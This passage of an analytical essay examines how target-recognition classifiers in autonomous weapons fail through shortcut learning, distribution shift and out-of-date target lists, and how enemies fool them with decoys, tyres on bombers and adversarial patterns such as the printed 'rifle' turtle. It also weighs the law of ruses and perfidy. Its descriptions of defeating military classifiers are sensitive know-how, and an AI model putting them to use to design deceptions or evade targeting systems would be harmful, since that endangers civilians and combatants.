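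Instructions and further training can reduce the problem. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to list misleading features before answering, its accuracy on their photographs rose from 16% to 42%, still about the level of guessing. Further training worked much better, raising one small model's accuracy from 35% to 78% on kinds of shortcut that the training had not included. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14%, which suggests that some of its earlier correct answers had relied on shortcuts.

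### Testing and training against shortcuts

The most direct way to test for a shortcut is to keep the vehicle and change the background. If the classifier's output changes, the background is affecting it. Shaya cites a study by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50% and 60% when they swapped the background clutter in the test images.

But a tester has to think of a cue before changing it, and a classifier can pass the test by relying on other shortcuts. Alavi gave a network pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues, such as a coloured tint or a border, that usually went with the right label. Changing one cue rarely changed the answer, because the other seven together had more influence. In three of five training runs, a test that looked only for changed answers found no shortcuts. A test that measured changes in the score found all eight.

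Developers can also change the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so rare images have little influence. Group-robust training divides the examples into groups, such as tanks on farmland and tractors on the range, and minimises the loss on the worst-performing group. In Alavi's comparison on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 74% with ordinary training, 86% with a group-robust method called GroupDRO, and 92% with a method that retrains only the network's last layer on balanced groups.

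These methods need someone to label the background as well as the object, and they need examples that break the pattern. In the tank and tractor example there are only 20 such cases, and if every tank in the data were on the range, there would be none to reweight. On Alavi's cat and dog pictures with four artificial cues, the worst groups were almost empty, and no group-robust method got above 44%.

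Developers can instead create the missing examples by pasting the vehicle onto other backgrounds and keeping the label. When Alavi did this on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 94% with exact cut-outs and 80% with edits from an image generator. The gap arose largely because many of the generator's edits did not really change the background, even though an automatic checker had accepted them.

Editing an image can also damage the object while leaving the label unchanged. In a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut, Alavi replaced the backgrounds and deliberately pasted the wrong kind of bird into 5% of the images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93% to 63%. A few bad edits can do this much harm because they make the bird a less reliable predictor of the label, while the watermark still predicts it.

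Removing one shortcut can also make errors from another more common. Suppose the army's camera prints a date in the corner of each picture and the farmers' cameras do not, so that the date stamp agrees with the label in 95% of the 1,000 images, which gives it log-odds of 2.9. When a tank with a date stamp is on farmland, the shape and stamp together weigh 5.1 against the background's 3.9, and the classifier is right. If the developer removes the classifier's reliance on the stamp, the shape's 2.2 is less than the background's 3.9, and the classifier calls the tank a tractor. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi saw it in the version of Waterbirds with watermarks. After training that removed the reliance on the watermark, accuracy on birds with a mismatched background and a matching watermark fell from 92% to 86%. Accuracy on the worst group still improved, as his theory predicts.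 In his model, the classifier gets every group right once the evidence from the object itself outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined, so developers don't need to find every shortcut.

Zaazou and Thomas have the best result for data in which the background always matches the object's class. They paste each object onto many random backgrounds, average the model's internal representations of the resulting pictures, and train the model to produce that average on any background. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 92%, even though the classifier's own training data contained no mismatched pictures. In another test, where all the training pictures showed cars on grass and trucks on water, the method added 30 points for CLIP. The method needs examples of objects separated from their surroundings, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only about 83% with rough boxes instead of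 exact outlines. It also can't help when the misleading feature is part of the object.

Some other attempts to train for invariance have done less well on radar images. *IRASNet* (2024) examined networks trained to produce the same features for simulated and real radar images, and found that they still based decisions on clutter. Features that stay the same across two datasets can include a shortcut present in both.

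Unlike a bird's species, the target status of a vehicle or building can depend on its surroundings. A plinth outside a museum is a reason not to attack the tank on top of it, and the lorries outside a hotel may be the only visible sign that troops are inside. Zaazou and Thomas acknowledge that their method reduces the model's ability to recognise backgrounds. A classifier insensitive to an object's surroundings will make fewer errors about what a vehicle is, but it cannot take the plinth into account. Developers would have to decide which parts of the background are relevant to the attack, and the training labels do not record this.

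### Explanations of single decisions

Saliency maps are meant to show what a classifier relied on by colouring each part of an image according to how strongly it affected the score. Shaya describes a 2018 study in which Heiligers and Huizing applied one method, Grad-CAM, to a network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR. The maps indicated that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types, a useful warning that a test score would not have given. Researchers also use maps to check remedies. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), maps of bird images highlight the backgrounds for an ordinary network and the birds for one trained with help from a language model.

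A map shows where the influential pixels are, but not which of their properties mattered. If it highlights the whole tank, the classifier may have responded to the tank's gun, its paint or the sharpness of the picture. Li and colleagues add that maps of single pixels do not measure the total effect of a region, so they used Shapley values.

A developer who checks a model's internal representations with only a simple detector can also wrongly conclude that a feature is gone. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes attempts to erase information about the background from the inner layers of the vision model DINOv2. After three of the methods, a linear detector could no longer identify the background, but a more powerful detector still could.

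## What happens when the link between signature and status changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a classifier was built on and those in which it is used. The tank classifier that failed when the fighting left the firing range is one example. Distribution shift is also a problem for a classifier that takes no shortcuts, because its error rates come from tests on particular vehicles, in one season, with one type of sensor.

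The same truck can produce different readings when snow covers it or a new sensor views it from another angle. Military trucks can also become rarer on a road, or a truck's status can change while it looks the same.

Britain's *Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2004) requires commanders to review target lists constantly for this last reason. Sari cites its example of an enemy headquarters, which stops being a military objective once the formation moves elsewhere. A sensor might register the change if the staff took their antennas and guards with them, but a target profile that describes only the building will still match it after they leave.

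### Where each change enters

Let k be the kind of thing in front of the sensor, such as a model of truck, and let x be the reading. Let s = 1 if the thing is a lawful target. Suppose that lawful and unlawful things of the same kind produce the same readings. Then the probability that something with reading x is a lawful target is

P(s = 1 | x) = Σ P(s = 1 | k) × P(x | k) × P(k) / P(x)

where the sum runs over all the kinds. Snow changes P(x | k), the readings that a given kind of thing produces. A withdrawal of military trucks changes P(k), how common each kind is. When the headquarters staff leave, P(s = 1 | k) changes, because a building of that description is no longer a lawful target.

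The denominator, P(x), is how often the sensor records x. It equals Σ P(x | k) × P(k), which contains no term for status, so a change of status alone does not change the readings, however many someone collects.

Machine-learning researchers similarly distinguish between covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. They usually define these shifts with a single label, which merges what a thing is with whether it is a lawful target.

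### Four versions of the same road

Suppose the earlier classifier, which has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, examines trucks on a road. Of the first 1,000 trucks, 100 are military, and all 100 are lawful targets. The table compares this traffic with three later versions of it.

| Traffic | Lawful targets marked | Other trucks marked | All marks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
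| 100 military, 900 civilian | 95 | 18 | 113 | 84% |
| 20 military, 980 civilian | 19 | 20 | 39 | 49% |
| 20 military, 980 civilian, false positive rate 10% | 19 | 98 | 117 | 16% |
| 100 military models, 40 of them now carrying aid; 900 civilian | 57 | 56 | 113 | 50% |

In the second row, the army has withdrawn most of its trucks. Precision falls from 84% to 49%, even though the classifier's error rates stay the same.

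In the third row, civilian trucks have also started to resemble the profile, perhaps because their owners fitted green canvas covers for the winter. The classifier now marks 10% of them, and only about one match in six is a lawful target.

In the last row the traffic looks the same as in the first, but the army has given 40 trucks to a relief agency, which has not repainted them. They no longer serve military action, so they are civilian objects. The classifier marks 38 of them, along with the 18 ordinary civilian trucks it marked before. Its false positive rate, measured against legal status, has risen from 2% to 6%, although it treats every truck as it did before.

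An officer who monitored only the number of matches would notice the army's withdrawal, because matches fall from 113 to 39. The officer would learn almost nothing from the totals in the last two rows, which are 117 and 113.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

Profiles that people write by hand have the same weakness. In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait mistook a Royal Air Force Tornado for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar transmitters, as the Harpy does. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

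The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a coded reply to the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. Equipment on friendly aircraft sends this reply. According to the summary, which gives no thresholds for speed, height or angle, the Tornado met the flight criteria as it began its descent towards its base. A missile attacking a radar would also descend towards its target. The Tornado was at about 18,000 feet, and the battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew.

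The flight criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado was flying at the speed and height prescribed for returning aircraft, but the published procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were.

The battery expected friendly aircraft to answer IFF, which should have made the missing reply better evidence, but a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would not answer either. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a power failure with no cockpit warning. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the classification. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used,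 so it had no second check.

As in the third row of the truck table, something that was not a target had come to resemble the profile. The share of matches that are friendly aircraft also depends on the base rate. It rises as more coalition aircraft fly home past a battery and as the enemy fires fewer missiles at it.

The Patriot's crew made the decision to fire, so it was not acting as an autonomous weapon in this case. The summary uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered generic threats more than false alarms.

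The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A wider picture of the airspace might also have helped them recognise it. The investigators could at least read the criteria in the hand-written profile and see that they were too broad. With a learned classifier, they would first have had to work out what the criteria were.

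### Accuracy reports from the US military

An often-repeated example of a trained classifier failing in new conditions comes from the US Air Force in 2021. The original account is Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) listed that December. Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental program that first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson put the program's accuracy on the second task at "maybe about 25 percent".

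He added that the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". The 90% in the headline is therefore the program's confidence, not an earlier accuracy that fell to 25%. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test cannot show which of them caused the low accuracy. Military Times repeated the story in 2026 and said the result came from "real conditions", but Defense One describes a test.

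Simpson blamed the training data. The usual remedy is to collect examples from more angles and under more conditions, but Defense One notes that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians. Developers may have plenty of satellite or drone images of a target and almost none from anywhere else. Many developers therefore add artificial images, which help only if they reproduce the differences that matter.

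The other well-known figures concern Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the project's target-recognition algorithms from the Maven Smart System, a wider software platform. The war in Ukraine was the first chance to see how Maven would work in a conventional ground war, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*.

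Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven's accuracy was closer to 60%, and could fall to 30% on a snowy day. *Project Maven* (2024), which quotes these figures, is openly hostile to Ukraine, so the snow figure needs some caution. But *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, also reports that the algorithms performed poorly in Ukrainian snow.

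If these percentages are true positive rates, they measure the share of tanks Maven found but not how often it mistook something else for a tank. Suppose it examined 100 tanks and 900 other vehicles and wrongly labeled 2% of the others as tanks. A fall from 60% to 30% would halve the number of tanks it found, but precision, the share of its tank labels that were correct, would fall only from 77% to 63%. If snow also made tractors look more like tanks, the danger to civilians would be greater than the reported figures suggest.

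The review also reports that the algorithms had difficulty recognising Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. An analyst counting tanks would call this an error, but for a weapon selecting targets, failing to recognise a wreck would often be the right result, though only by accident. Failing to recognise a working tank under snow is an error in both uses.

Neither set of figures describes current systems. Accuracy collapsed on new scenes in Shaya's 2026 experiments, which suggests that the problem has persisted since the systems of 2021 and 2024. But the experiments used a research dataset of civilian vehicles, so they cannot provide an error rate for any weapon in use. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times in 2026 said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator.

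### Checks for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input resembles the data a classifier was trained on. A simple version treats low confidence as a warning. This version would probably have missed the problem in the Air Force test, where the program had high confidence in wrong answers.

Another version measures how far a new image lies from the training images, using the numbers that a network computes in its inner layers. Developers choose a cut-off, perhaps one that 95% of ordinary images pass, and the weapon holds fire on anything beyond it. Missiles seen from above or a tank under snow might well fail this check. The weapon would miss some real targets, including 5% of those in ordinary conditions, but missing a target is usually safer than making a wrong strike.

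This check does little to detect a change in base rates, because every truck on the road may look familiar even when military trucks have become rare. Someone with readings from 1,000 trucks could notice that matches had fallen from 113 to 39 after the army withdrew. A weapon that passes ten trucks would register, on average, about one match before the withdrawal and fewer than one after it, a difference too small to detect.

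### Recalibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 really are targets. Recalibration adjusts the scores to make this true in new conditions. When only the base rate has changed, from b to b′, there is an exact correction:

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

In the truck example, a match originally has odds of 95 to 18, or 5.28, of being a military truck. When the base rate falls from 10% to 2%, the formula gives odds of 0.97, a probability of 49%, as in the second row of the table. A weapon with a threshold of 0.8 would no longer fire.

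The correction requires the new base rate, which a commander may not know. If the error rates have stayed the same, one can estimate it from m, the share of all trucks that the classifier marks:

b′ = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the second row, m is 3.9% and the estimate is correct, at 2%. In the third row, where civilian trucks have come to resemble the profile, m is 11.7%. Someone who still assumed a false positive rate of 2% would estimate a base rate of 10.4%, and the correction would then give a precision of 85%, when the true precision is 16%. A method that works perfectly for one kind of shift can therefore overstate precision under another.

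Developers can avoid that assumption by collecting a new sample, finding the right answers and adjusting the program's confidence scores to fit them. In the Air Force case, this would have lowered the program's confidence towards 25%. The program would not have recognised any more missiles than before, but a weapon with a high confidence threshold would have stopped acting on the program's mistakes.

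Neither check reveals that 40 trucks now carry aid. Their readings are the same as before, so out-of-distribution detection does not flag them. The share of marks is still 11.3%, so the estimated base rate is still 10% and the calculated precision is still 84%, although the true precision has fallen to 50%.

A new labelled sample would help only if the people labelling it knew about the gift to the relief agency. Annotators working from the images would label all 100 vehicles as military trucks and confirm the old result. If someone supplied the correct legal status, recalibration would lower the score of every truck with that appearance, including the 60 that the army still uses. To pick out the agency's 40 trucks, the system would need something like a list of them.

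### Keeping status information current

Lists can also be out of date. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). No classifier picked out the school by its signature. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders said the complex would have been a target selected in advance, probably from a list the United States had compiled over decades.

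The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The site had visibly changed, unlike the headquarters in the British manual. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that walls and entrances separated the school from the military area by about 2017. Images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures.

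The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating its entry. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still labelled the building as part of the military installation. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and much of this account depends on unnamed officials.

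Some of those officials said that staff at US Central Command had expected the Maven Smart System to detect outdated intelligence, The Free Press Journal reports. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. A program that compared each database entry with recent images might have flagged the school, because its appearance had changed, but it would not have flagged an empty headquarters that looked the same as when it was staffed.

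The law already requires attackers to keep checking. Sari writes that target verification, the duty to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is lawful, continues until the attack begins. The Danish and Norwegian military manuals state that putting a person or object on an approved list does not settle whether they are a lawful target. Norway's manual also requires soldiers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him.

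A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can shorten the time between the last check and the strike. Suppose an enemy headquarters moves once a day on average and is equally likely to move at any hour. The chance that it is still in the same building t hours after the last check is e^(−t/24), which is 90% after two and a half hours, 37% after a day and less than 0.1% after a week. The building could match the weapon's profile equally well at all three times.

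The commander could set a time limit based on the estimate of one move a day, and staff could call off the attack by radio if they heard that the headquarters had moved. But the estimate comes from intelligence about the enemy's habits, and the enemy may move the headquarters sooner if they expect an attack.

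## What happens when an enemy manipulates the signature

An enemy who knows or guesses what feature a weapon responds to can change that feature on the objects the weapon is looking for. In the earlier formula for whether a match is a lawful target, this gives the enemy partial control over P(x | k), the probability that an object of kind k produces reading x. Snow also makes tanks harder to recognise, but it covers tractors as well and doesn't favour either army.

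Some people, such as spammers, try to fool commercial classifiers, but most of what these classifiers sort comes from people with no interest in doing so. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI's success in peaceful commerce may be a poor guide to how it will perform in combat. AI needs many opportunities for training, and wars are rare. Companies also operate under enforced laws, whereas a soldier who fools an enemy weapon is doing his job and may die if he fails.

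Spoofing means deliberately changing or imitating a signature to mislead a classifier. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, expects spoofing to become more common as military AI spreads. He gives an example from Ukraine in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). The Ukrainians built acoustic sensors to locate low-flying Russian drones, the Russians muffled the drones, and the Ukrainians adjusted their detection algorithms.

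Muffling a drone hides its signature, which lowers the classifier's true positive rate. A decoy imitates a signature so that the weapon strikes something of little value. If an army has 10 missile launchers and sets out 40 decoys that match the profile as often as the launchers do, only one match in five is a launcher. A third technique adds a pattern that means nothing to a person but can make the classifier miss a tank or match a harmless object.

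### Evasion and decoys in practice

A well-known case of hiding from a trained system comes from DARPA's Squad X programme, which was developing ways to detect people approaching a squad in a city. Paul Scharre describes it in *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises it. For six days, a squad of marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to touch the system's robot without being detected.

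The system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. They only had to guess that a system trained on people walking would miss people who did something else, which they could do without access to the software.

This was a small test. A system that detected 30% of such attempts would miss all eight in about one test in 17, if the attempts were independent. Scharre also cautions that the result does not show what AI could do even in 2023. But the marines took only a day to find several disguises that worked, none of which would have got them past an attentive sentry.

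In 2023, satellite images showed tyres on top of Russian bombers at the Engels-2 airbase. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reported tyres on at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 aircraft. The tyres appeared just after Ukraine announced that it had modified its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit land targets. The new version reportedly has an infrared seeker that forms an image of the target. The practice continued, and DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of bombers at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle.

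Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in CSIS's public panel *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024) that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treats her remark as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. Her remark is good evidence that the tyres can confuse image recognition, but she did not report that any missile had missed because of them.

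Ukraine's largest attack on the bombers doesn't settle the matter either. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, sent small drones against aircraft at five bases, including Olenya, and hit aircraft at four, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). UNITED24 Media's *Inside Ukraine's AI Drone Strike That Cost Russia $7 Billion* reports that the Ukrainians had trained the drones' AI to recognise aircraft, using Poltava, which has a museum of bombers, as the training site. But the drones combined automatic functions with manual control, according to Hromadske's *Ukraine's SBU releases drone footage of Spiderweb strikes on Russian strategic aircraft*, and an operator watching a video feed can recognise a bomber with tyres on its wings. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), published the day after the attack, gives further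 reason not to assume that software chose the targets.

Decoys are common on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Russia has painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2 and of a submarine at a naval base. According to The War Zone, Ukraine has used physical decoys more than Russia has. The article also quotes General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, who doubted that an inflatable F-35 would deceive a modern opponent. A convincing decoy would have to imitate the aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life", such as the movements around it. Better classifiers make decoys more expensive, but a cheap decoy is still worthwhile if it draws an expensive missile.

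### Patterns that only a machine responds to

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier fail. Early examples were mostly digital images, and they often stopped working when printed and photographed from another angle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues made solid objects that fooled a classifier from most angles.

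Researchers took computer models of a turtle and a baseball and picked a wrong label for each at random, "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. They then computed surface colours that would make an image classifier give the wrong label on average over many simulated viewpoints and lighting conditions, 3D-printed the objects and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% and a baseball in 10%. It had classified ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time.

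Kwik bases a fictional war crime on this experiment. An army called Beta hands out printed turtles at a market in a town that its enemy, Alpha, occupies. Alpha's automatic sentry guns classify the turtles as rifles and kill dozens of villagers on their way home. Kwik thinks this could happen with today's weapons, but the experiment doesn't show this, because Athalye and colleagues had full access to the classifier and tested the turtles only on that classifier. Beta would need either Alpha's software or a pattern that also works on software Beta has never seen.

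More recently, Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed printed patches to lower an aerial detector's confidence that a car was present. They put one patch on the car's roof, or laid strips on the ground around the car or along its two sides. In simulation, the strips around the car worked best, reducing confidence by 86% on average. In real aerial images, the roof patch did better, cutting confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. A car that would normally score 0.9 would then score between 0.18 and 0.31, low enough to hide it from a weapon with a threshold of 0.5.

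The strips left the car unchanged, so their success in simulation is another sign that detectors use an object's surroundings. They did worse outdoors, which shows that a simulation can't reliably predict which deception will work in the field. Adding simulated weather when designing the patches didn't necessarily help.

Woo and Lee also assumed full knowledge of the detector, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary enemy could achieve. The detector, YOLOv3, dates from 2018, and newer models might respond differently. They are unlikely to be immune, given the errors that Yang and colleagues found in image-reading chatbots, but that study did not use pictures designed to fool a model.

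### Predictive features that an enemy can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these failures come from features that really do predict the label. More data or better engineering may therefore not remove them.

They define a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. The label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

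E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robustly* useful if it still tends to agree after an opponent has made the most damaging change δ from a permitted set Δ:

E[min over δ in Δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature is called non-robust if it predicts the label in ordinary data but an opponent can make it indicate the wrong label. Training to minimise average loss does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, so a classifier will use both.

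To show that non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues made changes to photographs that people could hardly see but that caused a standard classifier to give a wrong answer. They then labelled each photograph with that wrong answer, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

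| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would score 10%. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a classifier that learned what dogs look like to a person would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The new classifier in the last row scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something else from the altered pictures that also distinguishes real cats from real dogs.

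The result doesn't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have constructed some that don't depend on useful features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their interpretation, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers whether such features are artefacts or real properties of the world that people can't perceive. A commander doesn't need to settle that question, because the features predict labels in ordinary photographs either way.

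For target profiles, the argument implies that the same features can make a classifier both accurate and vulnerable. A developer can expose a shortcut such as the firing-range background by testing on new terrain. A non-robust feature might pass that test on every kind of terrain, because it is correlated with tanks until someone has a reason to change it. High precision in tests without an opponent is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will be precise when an enemy is trying to fool it.

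Under this definition, robustness also depends on Δ, the set of changes the opponent can make. Ilyas and colleagues consider small changes to an image. Training a classifier against the worst of those changes makes it more robust to them, but often lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. An army can also drape nets over a tank or build an inflatable one, and against those changes even the tank's outline is non-robust.

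Features hold up best when an enemy can't change them without giving up a military function. If a radar crew switches off its radar to hide from a Harpy, the deception works, but the radar can't detect aircraft while it is off, so the attacker still achieves his aim for that time.

### Who learns the profile

Computer scientists study this kind of contest as strategic classification. People who know how a classifier treats a feature will change the feature if the benefit is worth the cost. Let p₁ be someone's chance of being struck with the feature and p₀ the chance without it. If V is the value they place on not being struck and c is the cost of the change, they will make it when

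(p₁ − p₀) × V > c

A civilian who shares the feature values their life as much as a soldier does, and may find the feature no harder to change. But they first have to know that it is dangerous. A farmer may know only that someone hit a neighbour's lorry, whereas soldiers belong to an organisation that can compare reports of what the enemy has struck, examine captured weapons and test disguises.

Suppose a weapon attacks lorries with green canvas covers. The area contains 100 military lorries, 95 of which have green covers, and 900 civilian lorries, 18 of which have green covers.

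| Stage | Military lorries matched | Civilian lorries matched | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the army learns the profile | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| Army changes 80 covers to blue | 15 | 18 | 45% |
| Attacker adds blue covers, which 200 civilian lorries have | 95 | 218 | 30% |

The army's change doesn't put more civilian lorries at risk. The same 18 match as before, but they are now more than half of all matches. The attacker's response is more dangerous, because it recovers the lost targets by including 200 more civilian lorries. An attacker could avoid this by dropping the feature, but would then find fewer targets.

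This asymmetry between soldiers and civilians is strongest for features that are easy to change and have little to do with fighting, such as the colour of a cover. Soldiers can't easily remove the gun from a tank. Civilians also learn from experience, but some couldn't change the feature even if they understood it. A driver, for example, may need to use the same road at night. The DARPA test illustrates how fast soldiers can learn, but the claim that civilians learn more slowly is a plausible assumption.

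An attacker could publish the target profile. That would be reasonable for a weapon that attacks emitting air-defence radars, because the enemy can do little with the information except switch the radars off. Announcing that a weapon attacks green lorries would protect civilian drivers but make the profile useless within days. If a profile works only while it is secret, that suggests its features have little to do with the reason for the attack.

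### Signs of protection

Designers could also give a weapon profiles of things it must not attack, such as ambulances. Soldiers would then gain by acquiring a feature instead of losing one. Article 36 warns that if people learn that a red cross or red crescent automatically stops certain weapons, the emblems may be at risk. Soldiers would have a reason to misuse them, and attackers would then have a reason to stop respecting them.

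Article 36 adds that such exceptions reverse the presumption of civilian status, so they put the burden on civilians to identify themselves and remove responsibility from commanders. Many kinds of vehicles serve as ambulances, and their markings are harder to see in some conditions, while a family fleeing in its own car has no such markings.

*A Next-Generation Protective Emblem* (2024), by researchers at institutions including the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Hamburg, is more hopeful and explores protective signs that work across several frequencies. Such a sign should reduce the number of ambulances that a weapon fails to recognise, but soldiers could copy it too. Encrypted signals, like the Mode 4 replies of military aircraft, are harder to copy. But someone would have to distribute the codes and maintain the equipment, which can fail without its users knowing, as it did for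 the Tornado's crew.

Article 36 thinks some such exceptions could be manageable. For example, a ship's missile defence could include one that stops it firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, since there are few ways for an aircraft to appear in that setting. It worries more that commanders will rely on exceptions to justify using weapons in more places. It suggests a rule that legal judgements must not assume a weapon will recognise and avoid civilians. Under that rule, an exception could still save an ambulance, but it could not make an otherwise unlawful attack acceptable.

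### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I allows deception through ruses of war, including camouflage, decoys and misinformation. But it prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that the law protects him, or requires him to protect someone else, while intending to betray that belief. Soldiers who pretend to surrender and then open fire commit perfidy.

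Whether a deception counts as a ruse depends on whether it exploits the protection the law gives to certain people. Armies have every incentive to deceive, as the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) explains, but if they could deceive without limit, each side would treat everyone as a potential cheat. People who are really surrendering or treating the wounded would then lose their protection. Tyres on a bomber don't exploit that protection, so they are a ruse. A patch that prevents a detector from noticing a tank seems similar to ordinary camouflage, so it is probably a ruse too.

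In Kwik's harder case, enemy soldiers wear sunglasses with a pattern that makes an autonomous tank classify them as Red Cross staff. They walk up to the tank and destroy it. A person would see soldiers in sunglasses, and the tank has no beliefs to betray. One could conclude that this isn't perfidy, because the treaty refers to the confidence of an adversary.

That reading is too narrow if the soldiers know how the pattern works. The tank holds fire because people set it to spare the Red Cross, and the soldiers exploit those people's respect for the law. The tank's owners may well respond by removing the exception, which is the result the rule exists to prevent. But Kwik points out that the soldiers may know only that the tank doesn't shoot at people wearing the glasses, not that it labels them as Red Cross staff. It is then hard to say that they intended to betray any confidence in the law.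 Even if they did know, destroying an empty tank would not meet the prohibition's requirement that an enemy be killed, injured or captured.

The turtles raise the separate question of who carried out the attack. Beta never takes control of Alpha's guns, so both sides could deny having had enough control to be responsible. Kwik's framework considers what the deceiver knew and intended. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* presents the full version for lawyers. Because Beta handed out the turtles to get civilians killed, Kwik classifies this as Beta's own attack, carried out through Alpha's guns, and a breach of the ban on attacking civilians. This seems right about Beta, but it leaves open whether Alpha, in a town full of civilians, should have used guns that fire at anything they classify as a rifle.

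### Human and machine mistakes

Camouflage and decoys fooled people long before computers existed. The American officials who chose to bomb the Al-Amiriyyah shelter misread a fence and barbed wire even though no one had set out to fool them. The fact that an enemy can deceive a weapon therefore does not by itself show that the weapon is worse than a soldier.

Some machine mistakes differ in kind from human ones. Nobody would confuse the turtle with a rifle, as the machine did, so a commander could not predict the error by looking at the turtle. A sentry who has never heard of soldiers hiding in boxes can still wonder why a box is moving and giggling. But an infrared sensor may detect a warm engine under paint that fools the eye. If people and machines make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's, provided that a person looks before the weapon strikes, which does not happen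 with an autonomous weapon.

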